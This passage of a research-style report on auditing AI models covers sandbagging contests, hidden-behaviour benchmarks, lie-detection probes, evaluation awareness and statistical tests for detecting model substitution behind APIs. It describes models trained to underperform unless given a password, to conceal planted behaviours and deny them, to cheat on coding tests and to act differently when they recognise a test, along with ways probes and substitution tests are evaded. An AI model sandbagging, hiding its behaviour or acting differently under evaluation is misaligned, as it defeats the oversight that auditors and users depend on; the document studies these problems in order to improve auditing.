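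Auditors with white-box access can fail badly too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run mostly by the UK's AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could, which a model might do to appear less dangerous. One team prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

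The investigating team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and apply probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. The black-box methods failed because the other team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a genuinely weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like real mistakes. The probes did better, flagging one sandbagger across many tests, but they also reacted to the odd habits, and the investigators didn't know which readings to trust.

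The investigators then had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it also raised the scores of some harmless models, so the team still classified only two of five correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

For many audits, though, whether a model has been sandbagging doesn't matter much. A government that wants to know if a model could help someone attack a power grid needs the model's score at full ability, and fine-tuning supplied that score. Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to recover than ones a model hides for reasons of its own.

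*AuditBench* is the largest comparison of this kind, and its results favour black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per attempt.

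With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Its three best tools were all black-box:

- In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the usual chat format. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of attempts.
- In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. This gave 53.2%.
- In prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets it carry on. This gave 51.6%.

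All three figures depend on a second AI model that generated a wide variety of prompts. Without it, the same techniques did no better than chat.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models, where the planted behaviour came from training documents and the training against confession was relatively weak. Where that training was stronger, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. The agent seems to have had trouble using the tools' output. In one case, a tool that picks out concepts from a model's activations pointed to the input formats of programming contests. This was an excellent clue, because the model had been trained to cheat on coding tests, but the agent asked only generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have caught the model, so these results probably reflect the limits of Claude Haiku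 4.5 as much as those of white-box access.

All three winning black-box techniques need control over the exact text that goes into the model, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Anyone with the weights has that control, but a cloud customer has it only if the API accepts such input, and chat APIs often don't. So the *AuditBench* results are good evidence that auditors don't need activations, but not that an ordinary customer account is enough.

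### How far more data can replace access

In a November 2026 study, Goyal and colleagues separately varied the auditor's access to the model, the amount of data the auditor collects from it, and the auditor's computing power. They measured computing power by the size of the probe, a small neural network that carries out the audit. They ran every combination of these three resources 64 times, for three audit tasks.

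The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model recommends 60% of the men who apply for a job and 45% of the women, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with gaps of various sizes. The auditor could send each classifier 4 to 100 queries, and used a probe with 500 to 200,000 weights.

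Access to the hidden layers reduced the average error in the estimated gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. The gap is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see plenty of them already has the relevant information. For a bias audit of a hiring tool, allowing more queries may help more than giving access to the weights.

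For the other two tasks, the probe had to separate dishonest responses from honest ones. Goyal and colleagues scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest response gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose a detector gives two dishonest responses scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest responses scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The dishonest response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

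#### Manipulated answers

In this task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's output for a different input. A lender under investigation might do this to hide how its model treats certain applicants. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers. To make each swap hard to spot, they chose a similar input that the classifier put in the opposite category with about the same confidence.

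Auditors who saw only the final yes or no scored about 0.50, no matter how many queries they sent or how large their probe was. A bare "yes" contains no trace of the input that produced it. Access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06, and the first hidden layer 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and still contains details that later layers discard.

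An auditor who holds the weights doesn't need a detector for this, since they can run the query on their own copy and see the real answer. The experiment is more relevant when a developer keeps the weights and sends auditors the activations. To deceive them, the developer would have to fake the activations as well as the answer, which is harder but perhaps not impossible.

#### Lies by language models

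The lie detection task used real open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The models had to say whether simple statements were true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", and were told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise got right. For example, when told to deceive, Llama replied that Bishkek is a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine. The auditor's probe had access to the question and the reply but not the instructions, and was trained on 100 to 3,000 labelled transcripts.

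This table gives the average AUROC across the four models with the largest probe.

| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, probabilities and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Text, probabilities and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and the activations of one hidden layer scored 0.92, while an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90. Adding five more layers barely improved the score. A developer could therefore give auditors most of the benefit by sharing one layer's activations without sharing the weights.

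The benefit of full access varied by model. With a smaller probe and 3,000 transcripts, it added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to spot from the text. Mistral was also the only model for which extra data could make up for the missing hidden layers. A rule about access based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

These scores fell sharply when Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lies that were not in the training data. In one kind, a user announced a harmful purpose and the model falsely denied knowing the answer to a question. In another, the model chose the wrong option in a multiple-choice question for the same reason. The average AUROC with full access and maximum data dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

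When the probes had access to hidden layers, training on 3,000 transcripts instead of 100 slightly lowered their average score on unfamiliar lies, by 0.015 to 0.028. One likely reason is that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to deceive. They were not given the instruction itself, but the language model was, and its activations may have carried a trace of it. That trace would be missing when a model lies without such an instruction.

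Real auditors rarely know in advance what kind of lie they are looking for, so their results will probably be closer to 0.67 than to 0.99. The finding that one hidden layer outperforms a large number of transcripts applies to familiar lies, for which the auditor already has labelled examples.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify data and computing power along with access, since an auditor can sometimes make up for less of one with more of another. That seems right, but the trade-offs they measured shouldn't go into a regulation yet. The classifiers in the first two tasks took five numbers as input and had 865 weights each. Muse Spark Open has almost a billion times as many. The language models in the third task are large enough to be useful products, but they are much less capable than frontier models, and the study covers only one type of audit on them.

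Recording the activations for all the familiar lies took only 2.4 hours of processor time across the four models, on specialised chips that anyone can rent. Someone with the weights can do this for very little money, but anyone else needs the developer's permission.

### When a model recognises a test

Safety tests lose much of their value if a model behaves better during them than in ordinary use. Auditors who see only the model's output can look for signs of this in what it writes, such as a remark that the situation seems staged. Auditors with the weights can also look for signs in the model's internal computations, even when it writes no such remark.

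*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes probes that use the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The probes also worked on types of prompts they hadn't been trained on. They classified many prompts from existing deception tests as test prompts, which suggests that such tests may be measuring how models behave under observation.

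Auditors with a model's weights can also change its activations as it runs. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to write computer code in a slightly different style whenever it appeared to be under evaluation. When they added a fixed list of numbers to its activations, the model behaved during the evaluation as if it were in ordinary use. An auditor who has only the outputs can make a test more realistic, but has no equivalent way to switch off the model's reaction to being tested.

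Meta's Muse Spark is an obvious candidate for an audit that uses the model's weights. Before its release in April 2026, the testing organisation Apollo Research found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had recorded up to then, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. The model's good behaviour in safety tests therefore might not carry over to real use, and customers who could only send prompts had no direct way to find out.

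Since October, outsiders have been able to train a probe on Muse Spark Open's activations, suppress the activations that mark a prompt as a test, and rerun the safety tests to see if the results get worse. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes software for fine-tuning the model, so they can also check for hidden abilities as Taylor and colleagues did. However, they would be studying version 1.2, not the model that Apollo tested.

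The model's size is another difficulty. At one byte per weight, Muse Spark Open takes up 816 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of the chips that Goyal and colleagues used. Meta advertises that it runs on Apple's most powerful desktop computers, because only 42 billion of its weights are active for any one token. Those computers are enough for sampling answers and perhaps for recording activations. Computing gradients and fine-tuning need much more memory, so many university groups will have to rent hardware or use a smaller model.

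### What the weights leave out

Some of the most serious discoveries about AI models have come from their training data. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found images of child sexual abuse in widely used public datasets. They could find these images because the datasets were open, and studying a model's weights would not have given them the same proof. Training data is also the best evidence of whether a developer used copyrighted books, or whether a model was trained on the questions in a test it did well on.

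The weights also don't include the product around the model. A company that runs a chatbot typically adds hidden instructions, filters, and tools such as web search, and may change any of them without changing the weights. An auditor who gets bomb-making instructions out of a downloaded model has learned something important about the model, but a filter might have blocked the same answer in the developer's app. To find out what a teenager would see in Meta's app, the auditor should test the app, so cloud access is better than a copy of the weights for that kind of question.

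Cloud-only release therefore limits some researchers more than others. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that among the studies it reviewed, most of those that had fine-tuned a model or examined its internal workings needed the weights. Studies based on prompting could also use closed models.

Researchers who need the weights can end up using the same old model for a long time. The sandbagging game, *AuditBench*, the probes for evaluation awareness and one of Goyal and colleagues' four lie detection experiments all used Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024. Researchers were still publishing new results about it in November 2026, after several newer generations of closed models had come out.

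## Can outsiders tell whether a cloud model is the one that was tested?

An audit describes a model as it was when the auditor had access to it. If the model runs on someone else's server, the owner can change it the next day and keep the name. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend automated monitoring of APIs to catch changes. What this monitoring can establish depends mostly on whether the checker has a copy of the model to compare with.

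### Why one name can cover different models

A customer of an API asks for a model by name and gets an answer from whatever the provider has put behind that name. Several things can change there:

- **Updates.** The developer may train the model further, for example to block a newly discovered way around its refusals.
- **Compression.** Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits, known as quantization, saves memory and money. Muse Spark Open would take up 1,632 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 408 at 4 bits. The compressed model usually gives similar answers, though not identical ones.
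- **Routing.** The provider may send requests to another model because it is cheaper or less busy. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) distinguishes full substitution, where every request goes to the other model, from mixed routing, where only some do.
- **Instructions and filters.** The provider may rewrite the system prompt (the hidden instructions that come before the user's message) or adjust its filters.
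- **Faults.** A software bug or a misconfigured server can make an unchanged model give worse answers.

On 29 January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, to a different one with about twice as many weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company recorded this in its public changelog. The paper also reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, although the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their worst. On the social network X, the chatbot Grok ran with an altered system prompt three times in 2025. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third.

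None of these looks like an attempt to cheat paying customers. The best evidence of such cheating concerns unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often to people in countries where the developers don't sell it. The researchers found 187 academic papers that had used these services. They also tested eight models at each of three resellers. Eleven of the 24 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to set questions with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially. What the resellers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 37% of medical exam questions right, compared with 84% for Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google.

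Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint matching a different model is evidence of substitution, but doesn't prove substitution or intent. But a researcher who published those medical results as Gemini's would have misinformed readers about Gemini, whatever the cause.

### What a hash establishes

Someone who downloads a model can check whether it is the one that was tested by comparing the two files' hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, which for the common SHA-256 function is 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same code, and changing one bit of one weight produces a completely different one. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that nobody could feasibly construct a second file with the same code.

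An auditor can therefore publish the hash next to the results. Years later, anyone with a copy can compute its hash, and if it matches the published one, they have exactly the file the auditor tested. The same method works for the installed files of a program like Photoshop.

A hash of the weights shows only whether the file is identical to the one that was tested. Saving the weights in another format changes the hash, even though the model behaves the same. The hash also doesn't cover the system prompt, the filters or the software that runs the model.

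The bigger limitation is that computing a hash requires the file. A provider could publish the hash of the audited model, but its customers can't compute the hash of the model running on the server to compare the two. Without further proof from the provider, they have to trust that the hashes match.

Outsiders can also ask the hosted model and a downloaded copy the same questions, but they have to use statistics rather than look for exact matches. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared answers to 100 questions, with both sides set to always choose the most probable token. The answers from the APIs never exactly matched those from their own copies. Chips and software differ slightly in how they round numbers, and one different token early in an answer can change everything after it.

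### A statistical test, step by step

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe one such method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. It requires a reference copy, meaning a copy of the claimed model that the checker controls. In their experiments it worked like this:

1. The checker takes 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and sends each one to the API once. Answers can be up to 30 tokens long.
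2. The checker generates 100 answers to each prompt with the reference copy, using the same settings.
3. The checker scores every answer by how unusual its words are for the reference copy. If a token was the copy's first choice at that point, it gets the logarithm of 1, which is 0. If it was the tenth choice, it gets the logarithm of 10, about 2.3. The answer's score is the average over its tokens.
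4. For each prompt, the checker finds where the API's answer falls among the 100 reference answers. If it scores higher than 37 of them, its rank is 0.37. A random number settles ties.
5. The checker tests whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The last step works because an answer from the same model is one more random sample like the others, so it is equally likely to have any rank. About ten of the 100 ranks should fall in each tenth of the range. A different model tends to use words that the reference copy would rarely produce, so its ranks cluster towards 1.

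To measure the bunching, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With n ranks sorted from lowest to highest, it is

ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum over i of [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

where rᵢ is the i-th rank and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where that rank would be if the spacing were perfectly even. With only four prompts, the even positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.15, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 are each 0.025 away, which gives a statistic of about 0.02. Ranks of 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give about 0.51. The same model would exceed roughly 0.46 only 5% of the time, so the checker would reject the second set. This cutoff also means that a completely honest provider fails one test in twenty.

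Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that substituted anywhere from none to all of the answers. Averaged over these substitution rates, the test detected 4-bit versions of three small models 39% to 64% of the time. It detected 8-bit versions only 5% to 13% of the time, and chance alone would produce 5%. When the provider had added a hidden prompt telling the model to ignore its safety training, the test detected the change 86% to 90% of the time on average.

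The researchers also tried the test on commercial APIs. In repeated trials, it flagged Llama 3.2 3B 96% of the time at one hosting company, Nebius, and 99% of the time at another, Novita. It flagged the researchers' own copy on a different chip 9% of the time. So the answers from Nebius and Novita differed from the reference, but the test can't show whether the cause was compression, a different setting or another model.

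### Allowing for honest differences

Providers can run the right model in different ways. They choose their own temperature (how much randomness goes into picking each token), discourage repetition to different degrees, and add their own system prompts, often without telling anyone. *AgentProv* (2026) found that such system prompts caused tests of a model's text to wrongly flag honest providers as having substituted another model. It proposes comparing which tools a model chooses when working as an agent. On 630 pairs of different models, this method detected every substitution.

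A trivial difference can cause a test to flag a model. When Zhu and colleagues ran an older test on Mistral 7B at the hosting company Hugging Face, it flagged the model in every trial. They traced the problem to a missing space at the start of each answer. After they put the space back, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), at TokenRhythm Technologies, designed *API-TAIL* to tolerate these differences. It also needs a reference copy, but uses it to score the API's answers directly. The score measures, in standard deviations, how much less probable an answer's words are under the reference copy than words the copy would typically generate itself. A typical answer scores around 0.

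The checker then finds the temperature at which the batch's scores balance around 0. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the answers together, so this adjustment removes most of their effect. Answers from a substitute model stand out individually, and the checker counts those that still score above 3. To set a limit for that count, the checker runs the reference copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and bases the limit on the one that produces the most such answers.

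If a provider secretly answers 10% of requests with a cheaper model, a batch of 200 requests will contain about 20 substituted answers, usually between 12 and 28. For short answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the provider fails the test if more than seven of the 200 answers stand out. Whether enough of the substituted answers stand out depends on how much the two models differ.

| Model secretly used for 10% of requests | Detected, short answers | Detected, long answers |
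|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from Alibaba's own platform | 42% | 0% |

Doubling the batch to 400 requests raises the 33% to 62% and the 69% to 93%, but the 0% doesn't change. Mei and colleagues don't explain why Alibaba's own copy of the old model is so hard to detect in long answers. This gap matters because quietly continuing to serve last year's version is one of the easier ways for a provider to save effort.

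The test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and answer lengths, with a median of 99%. Across 26 endpoints (particular models at particular providers) that appeared to be free of substitution, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, and most were below 1%. An audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on a specialised chip. A customer could easily run one every month, but monthly audits of the endpoint with the highest false-alarm rate would wrongly flag it about once every 14 months.

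Mei and colleagues excluded from the 26 any endpoints documented as adding their own system prompt. When they tested one of these separately, their method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Heavily compressed 4-bit versions mostly passed, especially on short answers. A heavily compressed model can therefore pass, and an endpoint may fail only because its provider has added instructions.

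They also adapted the test by Zhu and colleagues to allow for the same range of legitimate settings, and found that it then detected none of the 10% substitution on short answers. This comparison comes from the makers of a competing test, but it illustrates a trade-off, because a test that allows for more legitimate variation will also miss more substitutions.

### Checking without a reference copy

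Both tests require the model's weights. Anyone with enough hardware can use the tests to check the companies that sell access to Muse Spark Open, but nobody outside Alibaba can do the same for Qwen4-Max.

| What an outsider is checking | What they can compare it with | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| A downloaded file | A published hash | Whether it is the same file |
| An open-weight model on another company's API | Their own copy | Whether the answers fit the claimed model |
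| A closed model from a reseller | The developer's API | Whether the reseller's answers differ from the developer's |
| A closed model on its developer's API | Earlier answers from that API | Whether something has changed |

For the last row, the cheapest method is to send the same short prompt repeatedly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They requested one token of output and recorded the probabilities the API reported for it. The probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared each day's averages with the next day's and flagged only very large jumps. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for an earlier test based on whole answers.

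They found 37 suspected changes, or just under one per endpoint per year. Surprisingly, 34 of these affected open-weight models. They found one at xAI, in Grok 4, and none at OpenAI in the equivalent of watching a single endpoint for almost seven years. Open weights evidently don't guarantee stable service to customers who rent the model from a host instead of running their own copy.

When Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about the changes, Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from a new chip or a new system prompt, so an outsider can show that Grok 4's answers shifted on a certain date but would need xAI to explain why.

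Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, report probabilities. For the others, the same group's 2026 study uses prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely. At the lowest randomness setting, the model alternates between the two words, and even a tiny change to its weights can make it always produce the same one.

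If two words are exactly equally likely, an unchanged model will still give the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time, so that result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance of getting it on five prompts in a row is one in 1,024. Chauvin and colleagues used up to five prompts, three times each, to check 53 endpoints every day for 23 days. They found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's replacement of the Mistral model, which the changelog confirmed. The causes of the other seven remain unconfirmed.

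A steady result is weaker evidence than a change. If a provider adds a filter that reacts only to questions about weapons, the response to the letter "x" will stay the same. Monitoring also can't detect changes made before it began. A researcher who tested a closed model in March and began recording in June can't find out whether it changed in between, unless someone else was keeping records.

### How a provider could recognise a test

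The discussion so far assumes that the provider treats a checker like any other customer. Cai and colleagues examined tactics a dishonest provider could use instead. They mostly simulated these tactics on open models and didn't document any company using them to deceive auditors.

A provider could evade a test by recognising it. The questions in well-known benchmarks are public, so the provider could compare incoming requests with them, send matches to the genuine model, and send everything else to the cheap one. It would pass every such benchmark while saving money on most of its traffic. The repeated letter "x" would be just as easy to spot. Zhu and colleagues tried to avoid this by using ordinary prompts and sending each only once, but they didn't test their method against a provider that knew exactly how it worked.

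A provider can also substitute only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues ran an older statistical test on providers that replaced some of a large model's answers with those of an 8-bit version. When 20% of the answers were replaced, the test detected the substitution no better than chance.

Outsiders may be unable to detect a compressed model even if the provider does nothing to disguise it. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers on thousands of answers to tell original models from their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Benchmark scores also helped little. The original Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test and the compressed version 77.8%, while the compressed version scored higher on a set of hard science questions. Asking a model what it was revealed at most its family, and usually not even that when a system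 prompt told it to call itself Llama.

They concluded that word probabilities provide the strongest evidence available from software, but a provider can stop reporting them. Anthropic's API didn't report them in March 2025, when Cai and colleagues surveyed the market. Several large providers had already restricted a related feature after researchers used it to reconstruct hidden information about their models. Chauvin and colleagues noticed that in September 2025 OpenAI began to reject requests through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens of GPT-4.1 output. This makes one-token monitoring more expensive. There are ordinary reasons for these restrictions, such as protecting trade secrets, and nobody has shown that the companies meant to block audits.

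### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

The best-known case of a mismatch between the model people tested and the model they could get involves Maverick, one of Meta's Llama 4 models. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, said the score was for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. The version that people could download was different.

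Meta had submitted the model as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which hinted that it was a custom version, and LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid those. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that readers of the leaderboard were not told that the score did not apply to the freely available model.

According to a press report preserved by the AI Incident Database, Meta replied that it experiments "with all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat and also did well on LMArena. It added that it had now released the open version. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, separately denied that the company had trained its models on benchmark questions.

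In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons that people had voted on. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that they showed the experimental version writing long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena also added the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd on 12 April.

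Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later went further than the company had, telling the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the interview, in which LeCun also aired other grievances against Meta. Still, his account fits what LMArena had found.

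LMArena could measure the difference because Meta had published Maverick's weights, so anyone could run the ordinary version and enter it in the same contest. If Maverick had been cloud-only, LMArena would have had to request the ordinary version through Meta's API and trust that the responses came from it.

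## Who can modify an AI model, and who can keep an old version for research?

People who downloaded Maverick could change the model as well as test it, and could keep using it after Meta had moved on to the next one. Customers of a cloud-only model can change its behaviour through instructions and sometimes through training, but only in the ways the developer offers, and they lose the result when the developer switches the model off.

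### Three degrees of modification

The mildest way to modify a model is to write instructions for it and choose its settings. A law firm might tell a hosted model to answer formally and cite statutes, and connect it to a tool that searches the firm's documents. None of this changes the model's weights. The instructions work only while they are in the text the model is processing, and they may fail if they conflict with the model's training.

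Prompts are also easy to move elsewhere. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for a feature that stored customers' prompts on its servers, and advised customers to move the text into their own code.

With developer-run fine-tuning, the firm sends examples of good answers and the developer trains a version of the model on them. The new version behaves differently even without instructions, but it stays on the developer's servers.

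People who hold a model's weights can fine-tune it on any data by any method, remove layers, merge it with a related model, or undo behaviour the developer deliberately added.

Photoshop has equivalents for some of this. A script resembles a set of instructions, because it specifies which existing functions the program runs and in what order. A plug-in is more like a tool connected to a hosted model, because it adds a function without altering Adobe's code. Adobe has no equivalent of developer-run fine-tuning, for which it would have to rebuild Photoshop to one customer's specification and rent out the result.

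| Degree of modification | What changes | Who holds the result | Nearest equivalent in Photoshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, settings and tools | What the customer sends with each request | The customer | Scripts and plug-ins |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Weights, based on the customer's examples | The developer | None |
| Direct change | Any weight, by any method | Anyone with a copy | Patching the program files, which Adobe forbids |

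Adobe forbade direct changes to its software both before and after its 2013 switch to Creative Cloud. Someone with open weights can do more to a model than a Creative Suite buyer was ever allowed to do to Photoshop, so a switch from open weights to cloud-only access takes away more than Adobe's switch did.

### How low-rank fine-tuning works

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers that each layer multiplies with its input. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in the grid. In 2021 Hu and colleagues at Microsoft proposed a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the original matrix W alone and learns a correction to add to it:

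W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Multiplying them gives a matrix the same size as W. Suppose W has three rows and three columns, B is a single column containing 1, 2 and 0, and A is a single row containing 0.1, 0 and 0.2. The rows of BA are then:

- 0.1, 0, 0.2
- 0.2, 0, 0.4
- 0, 0, 0

The six numbers in A and B determine all nine numbers in the correction. But every row of the correction is a multiple of the same row, which limits the corrections this method can produce. The rank is the number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A. A higher rank allows more varied corrections but needs more numbers.

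The saving is much greater for large matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B and A contain 32,768 each, or 65,536 together, which is 0.39% of the original.

B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and the model is unchanged when training begins. Training then adjusts only A and B. Afterwards, the owner can add BA to W permanently or keep A and B in a small separate file, called an adapter. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the number of trained weights about 10,000-fold and the memory needed for training to about a third.

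In 2024 Biderman and colleagues found that low-rank training usually taught models less about programming and mathematics than full fine-tuning did, although the models kept more of their other abilities. An auditor who uses only low-rank training to look for hidden abilities might therefore underestimate them.

An adapter is useless without the model it was made for, much like a Photoshop plug-in without Photoshop. This suits companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, because they can keep one copy of the model and load a different small adapter for each customer. Even if the company gave the customer the adapter, the customer would still depend on the company for the model.

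### What OpenAI's fine-tuning service allows

OpenAI has sold fine-tuning for years. A customer chooses a supported model and supplies a dataset. According to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the customer gets back the job's status and, when the job finishes, the name of the new model. The customer can then use that name to send requests to the model.

Customers have some control over the training. The options in OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* include preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts. Customers can choose how many times the training goes through their data and use versions saved partway through. They can raise or lower the learning rate, which controls how far each step shifts the weights, but only by multiplying a rate that OpenAI picked.

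A researcher can use such a service to study how training changes a model's answers, but can't see which weights changed or how the activations differ. They also can't tell from the new model's name whether OpenAI trained all the weights or a low-rank correction.

The developer can also reject a customer's training data. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it said it would screen the examples for unsafe content. This screening is sensible, but it could block an auditor who wants to test whether fine-tuning brings back a dangerous ability.

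OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it also stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027, but they can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

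A fine-tuned model may not stay usable for long. In a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer complained that OpenAI offered only versions of GPT-4.1 for training on examples and only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI has set end dates of 23 October 2026 for o4-mini and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1. Someone who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will have little more than a week to use the result.

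Another participant in the discussion expected six months' notice before GPT-4.1 was retired. Under its policy, OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4.1 on 14 October, three months ahead, and gave no reason in its schedule for the shorter notice.

The customer's complaint implies that OpenAI justified the closure by saying its newer models follow instructions well enough without fine-tuning. That may be true for many businesses, but it doesn't help researchers who study the effects of training itself.

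Adobe kept scripts and plug-ins when it moved to subscriptions, so someone reasoning from Creative Cloud would probably have expected OpenAI to keep fine-tuning too. OpenAI's decision to withdraw it shows that a developer can remove a method of modification, and that customers can't preserve what they made with it. One company's decision doesn't prove that hosted fine-tuning is disappearing everywhere.

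### The hardware for 816 billion weights

Anyone who downloads Muse Spark Open can fine-tune it without asking Meta to run the job, but they need enough memory to hold it. Its 816 billion weights take up 816 gigabytes at one byte each. Apple's Mac Studio desktop comes with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, so two of them can hold the model with about 200 gigabytes to spare.

At the model's native precision of two bytes per weight, however, the weights take up 1,632 gigabytes, which is more than two Mac Studios can hold. Meta's statement that they can hold the entire model is true only of a compressed copy.

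The tests in Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) used a 4-bit version of about 493 gigabytes. That is more than the 408 gigabytes that four bits per weight would take, because such formats also store scaling factors and often keep some weights at higher precision. Even this version doesn't fit on one machine, because the model needs extra memory for its calculations. On four machines it produced over 36 tokens per second, faster than most people read.

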